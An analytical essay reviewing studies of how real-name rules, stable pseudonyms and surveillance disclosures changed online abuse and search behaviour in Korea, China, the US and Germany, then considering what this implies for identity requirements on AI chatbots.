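Cho and Kim collected posts from two political forums: a large portal's, which showed nicknames, and a newspaper's, which had always shown real names. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, then did the same for the previous year, when there was no such law.

| Forum | Year | Posts with swearing, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
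|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, nicknames shown | 2007, law begins | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, nicknames shown | 2006, no law | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, real names shown | 2007, law begins | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, real names shown | 2006, no law | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the portal fell by about 1.5 percentage points when the law took effect, whereas it had risen slightly in the same weeks a year earlier. Little changed on the newspaper's forum, where people already used their names. Cho and Kim conclude that the law reduced abuse on the portal.

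But swearing on the newspaper's forum fell by 1.7 points in the summer of 2006 without any new law, so ordinary changes in what people were arguing about could cause a drop as large as the one on the portal.

The law doesn't seem to have made individual users stop swearing, though some may have sworn less often. Of 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32 percent swore again in the month after it, compared with 30 percent of a similar group in 2006. Part of the overall drop may have come from a change in who was posting.

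The law may also have changed less than its name suggests. Most large Korean websites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. The main differences for them were that the government now required the check and that the news covered it heavily.

The evidence on participation is mixed. In the three weeks after the law took effect, the portal's forum averaged 388 posts a day, down from 462, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months both numbers rose sharply, which Cho and Kim attribute to political controversies. Among people who had posted in the month before the law, 31 percent posted again in the next month, compared with 37 percent a year earlier. On the newspaper's forum, the share rose from 43 to 54 percent.

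In an earlier study, *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), Woo, Nah and Choi looked at a different forum for only ten days on either side of the change. They found fewer posts, replies and active network addresses, and more people deleting what they had written. Abuse fell in replies, mainly those to abusive posts, but not in the posts that started discussions. The law may have discouraged people from responding to insults in kind, while doing little about those who started the fights.

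The regulator's own figures were the least favourable. Its study found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012).

### The stolen data and the court's ruling

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses and encrypted resident registration numbers. Koreans used their registration numbers with banks, employers and the government, so they couldn't easily replace them.

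Large websites had been collecting registration numbers before 2007, so the real-name law was probably not the only reason these companies held so much data. But the law required many of them to keep identity records, even if they would have preferred to collect less. In December 2011 the regulator announced it would end the requirement.

The Constitutional Court struck the law down first, on 23 August 2012. The challengers were three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites, and an online newspaper that had to check its readers' identities. In a unanimous ruling, the judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim but found that the government had less intrusive ways to pursue it. Police could often trace an offender through a network address, websites could take down illegal posts, and victims could sue. Offenders might escape identification by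 using someone else's computer, but they might also escape it under the real-name law by using someone else's registration number.

This argument is weaker for AI assistants, because an AI company can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

The judges also objected to how many people the law affected. It applied all year, on most major websites, to everyone who wanted to post, and so treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". If nobody deleted a post, the website might have to keep the writer's identity forever. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number often couldn't post at all. The judges thought people unsure of what the law prohibited would stay silent to be safe.

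Finally, the court doubted that the law worked. The regulator's research didn't show a significant drop in abusive posts, and Korean users could move to foreign websites that didn't check identities. The second point resembles the argument that if an AI assistant required a login, users would switch to one that didn't, though the court gave no figures for how many people had moved.

The court's view of readers may be the most relevant part of the ruling for chatbots. The law's wording could have covered people who only read a forum, but the judges said there was no need to identify them because reading doesn't violate anyone's rights. Asking an assistant a question is more like reading than posting, since nobody else sees it. But unlike a forum page, an assistant can also write a scam email or malware on request.

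The ruling did not end the debate in South Korea. ETNews reported in 2019 that politicians wanted to bring back some form of identity disclosure to deal with malicious comments. In 2022 the court upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Names that other readers can see

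Researchers could compare the two reasons for behaving better during the last months of the Korean law. In the campaign for the April 2012 general election, some news sites still checked identities while others had stopped. All of them also let people comment through a social media account, which put a link to the person's profile beside the comment. The identity check identified commenters to the website, while the social media login identified them to other readers.

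In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) used software to find swearing and name-calling in 13,219 comments by 5,753 people on 26 of these sites.

| Comments | Share that were abusive |
|---|---|
| On sites that checked identities | 18.1% |
| On sites that didn't | 11.5% |
| From people using a social media account | 10.7% |
| From people not using one | 17.0% |

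Abuse was more common where the website knew people's names and less common where readers could see their profiles. Cho and Kwon suggest that people care more about how they look to others than about a distant risk of punishment.

That may be right, but the comparison has a serious weakness. Only five of the 26 sites still checked identities, and very active commenters wrote 48 percent of the comments there, compared with 21 percent elsewhere. These five sites may have attracted angrier people. Cho and Kwon found the same pattern when they compared equally active commenters, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the sites. People also chose whether to use a social media account, and someone planning to insult a politician might well avoid using one. The study therefore suggests that identity checks don't reliably prevent abuse, but it gives little reason to think they cause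 it.

*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016), a German study, found that an audience doesn't always make people more polite. The study examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the website openPetition, posted between 2010 and 2013. Signers had to give the website a name and address but could hide their name from the public, and about 29 percent of commenters did.

Commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them. Rost and colleagues counted insults, swear words and expressions of disgust using a list of 1,481 words. Their score was the number of such words plus one, and it was about 2 percent lower for commenters who hid their names. The difference was larger for controversial petitions, for petitions linked to a scandal, and for people who wrote about fairness.

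Rost and colleagues argue that these people saw themselves as standing up for what was right. Someone who thinks a minister is corrupt has no reason to be ashamed of saying so, and people take a complaint more seriously when it has a name on it. The study can't prove this explanation, because commenters chose whether to hide their names. It also didn't cover people who are anonymous to the website, since openPetition asked everyone for a name.

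### Why a stable pseudonym can work better than a real name

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules for commenters twice. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) compared the periods before, between and after the changes, using about 45 million comments posted between January 2013 and early 2015.

| Period | What a commenter needed | What other readers saw |
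|---|---|---|
| Until December 2013 | An account that was easy to replace | Any name the person chose |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | For new users, an account verified through Facebook | Usually a nickname |
| From June 2014 | A Facebook account | The person's Facebook name and picture |

Moore and colleagues measured how much a comment sounded like reasoned argument, not how rude it was. They used a score based on the kinds of words in the comment. Long words, causal words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps" raised the score, along with four other kinds. Words expressing certainty, such as "absolutely", lowered it, as did negations and words such as "except". For each kind of word, they calculated how many standard deviations the comment was from average, then added or subtracted that number. A comment one standard deviation above average for causal words and average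 for everything else would score 1. If it were also one standard deviation above average for certainty, it would score 0.

The score rose when the site made accounts harder to replace and fell when it switched to Facebook names. To check whether the score rose only because troublemakers had left, Moore and colleagues followed 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. Their scores rose by 0.24. For comparison, an earlier study of the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from governing and opposition parties.

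Moore and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two properties of a real name. It is durable, so people can't easily drop it and start again, and it is connected, so what they write can follow them to their family, friends and employer. A stable pseudonym is durable but not connected. Its users can still gain or lose a reputation among other commenters, which Friedman and Resnick's game also relies on, but they don't have to consider what their family or employer will think of every comment.

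Moore and colleagues suspect that people began writing partly for their friends once their Facebook names appeared, and so had less reason to justify themselves to strangers who disagreed. This would explain why comments under real names contained less argument, even if they were more polite.

The second result is weaker than the first. Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people through the change to Facebook names, and all of them had already linked their accounts to Facebook. The site may also have changed its moderation at the same time, and there was no similar site with unchanged rules to compare it with. The number of people commenting fell sharply over the whole period, so the better comments came from a smaller group.

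The stable pseudonyms in this study were also linked to Facebook accounts, so someone could probably have traced many of them. The study shows that people can argue well without seeing each other's real names, but it can't show whether a company needs to know those names.

For an AI company, the useful part is durability, which makes a ban matter even if the company doesn't know who owns the account.

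### Identity rules in China

China kept and extended the kind of rule that South Korea abandoned. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires online platforms to check the real identities of people who post, though users may still appear under nicknames.

Two studies measured the effects of the change and found different results. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two popular Chinese investment platforms that adopted identity checks at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that had started checking identities, relative to the other. *The Impact of Anonymity*, by Li and Hui, examines piracy in more than 1.9 million posts from three forums. Piracy fell very briefly after the rule took effect, then rose above its earlier level.

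The difference may depend on what people stood to lose. Someone who spreads a false rumour about a company's shares might reasonably fear a fine. People who share films may have been afraid at first, then noticed that nobody was punished. If so, identity checks deter people only while they believe someone will use the information.

China has applied similar rules to AI. Its regulations on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, cover software that generates text and dialogue as well as images and video. Companies must check users' identities, for example with a mobile phone number or an identity card number, and must not let unverified people use their services to publish information. A draft of China's later rules for generative AI repeated the identity requirement. The final version, in force since August 2023, left it out, but the deep synthesis regulations still applied.

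Phone numbers in China are registered to people who have shown identification, so the authorities can find out who owns an account that uses one, even if the account seems pseudonymous. In a country that sells SIM cards without identification, an investigator can learn much less about the owner from a phone number.

Both Chinese studies are about what people post for others to see, and neither covers AI assistants. They can't show whether people in China avoid asking a chatbot certain questions because the provider knows who they are.

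### Reading and searching after the 2013 disclosures

Edward Snowden's disclosures provide better evidence on private questions because they changed what people believed about being watched. In June 2013 Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet data the agency was collecting. People could still use Wikipedia and Google as before, and what they read was no more visible to others, but they had more reason to think that a government might be keeping track.

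Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism, choosing topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading these articles is legal, but visits fell by almost 30 percent after the June 2013 surveillance disclosures, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). The study covered 32 months. Average monthly views of the articles were 526,614 lower after June 2013 than before, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

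Public interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for instance, may have raised visits just before the disclosures and made the later drop look larger. Penney compared these articles with less sensitive ones about US security forces. Visits to those fell much less, as Lincoln Daily News reports, so a general loss of interest in security or in Wikipedia can't easily explain the result. But a bombing would probably attract more readers to articles about terrorism than to articles about security agencies, so the comparison doesn't rule out the bombing's effect.

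Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government and how likely it was to embarrass them in front of a friend, which let the study examine fear of punishment and shame separately.

In one version of the study, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent. Lincoln Daily News gives a figure of 5 percent for earlier research on sensitive searches. Americans did not search less for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts", though people in other countries did, according to Priceonomics. This suggests that Americans were deterred more by fear of the government than by embarrassment. The results abroad are harder to explain, since news about an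 American spy agency gave people no obvious new reason to be ashamed in front of their friends. People there may have disliked the idea of any stranger reading their searches.

Some reports exaggerated these findings. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, objected to a claim that Americans had "stopped searching" for forbidden words. It described the change as small but definite, at a time when searches in general were still increasing.

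Google's data shows how popular a search term is, but not who searched for it or why. IZA World of Labor adds that Google doesn't fully explain its method or always locate users correctly, and that a search term's meaning can change over time and between places. A fall of 5 or 10 percent is small enough for such problems to matter.

Neither study can follow individual people, so neither can show whether someone gave up on a question or looked for the answer somewhere more private. Lincoln Daily News mentions surveys that found a sharp increase in the use of privacy-protecting browsers and communication tools. Switching is a much smaller loss than giving up for someone who needed the information, but an AI company trying to detect misuse can't distinguish the two, because it no longer sees the question in either case.

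Surveys don't always agree with the traffic figures. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a survey of Muslim Americans, who have more reason than most to worry about surveillance. About 77 percent said they didn't know any other Muslims who had changed their online behaviour to avoid it. The survey may have missed some changes, because people may not want to tell a telephone interviewer that they are hiding something from the government, and they may not know what their friends search for. But the drop in traffic may also have come from a fairly small number of people.

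### What people might keep from a chatbot

There doesn't seem to be a published study that compares what the same kinds of people ask an assistant with and without an account. The older evidence can still help, depending on who gained the ability to identify people in each case:

| What changed | Who could newly identify or watch people | Closest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's identity checks | The website and, on request, the police | An ID check before chatting |
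| The Huffington Post's harder-to-replace accounts | Mainly the website | An account tied to a phone number |
| Facebook names beside comments | Friends and other readers | None in a private chat |
| The 2013 disclosures | A government agency, as people now believed | News that a company reports some chats to the police |

The last row most closely matches the situation of someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about drugs, extremism or a crime. It suggests that fear of punishment can discourage lawful questions even when no login is required. If so, guest access helps people ask freely only when they believe it makes them hard to identify. A visitor who knows the company can see their network address may still hold back.

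Being watched may discourage chatbot users more than search engine users, because people tell chatbots more. A search for "overdose symptoms" reveals little, but someone asking a chatbot might mention their age, their medication and what happened last night. But many people use assistants every day without thinking about who might read the chats, and news about surveillance may stop affecting them after a few months.

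Shame still matters a little in private chats, because an account usually saves past conversations and a partner, parent or flatmate who uses the same computer might open them. For someone living with an abusive partner, this could be more dangerous than anything the company might do. Guest mode avoids this risk by not saving the chat to an account, but an account that kept no visible history would avoid it too.

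Studying only people with accounts would underestimate the effect. Suppose 1,000 visitors have a sensitive but lawful question. A new login rule makes 150 of them leave, and 10 percent of the 850 who sign in decide not to ask. Only 765 people ask, a loss of 23.5 percent. A survey of account holders would find a loss of 10 percent, because it would miss the 150 who left.

An AI company could measure this by randomly giving new visitors guest access, an account that saves their chats where they can see them, or an account with no visible history. It would count lawful questions about sensitive topics, including visitors who left in the total. If people asked fewer such questions only when the history was visible, the likely reason would be fear that someone at home might see it. If they asked fewer with either kind of account, they would probably be worried about the company or the police,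 or put off by the form. A fourth group, asked to fill in an equally long form that didn't identify them, would help separate the last two explanations.

OpenAI may already have the data for a rougher test. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it announced that it would refer more users to the police. It could compare how often guests and account holders asked lawful questions about violence before and after the announcement, much as Penney did with Wikipedia. If account holders cut back more than guests, that would suggest being identifiable had made them more cautious. The shooting itself would have changed what people wanted to ask about, so OpenAI would also need to compare questions about violence with questions on topics equally prominent in the news but unlikely to interest the police.
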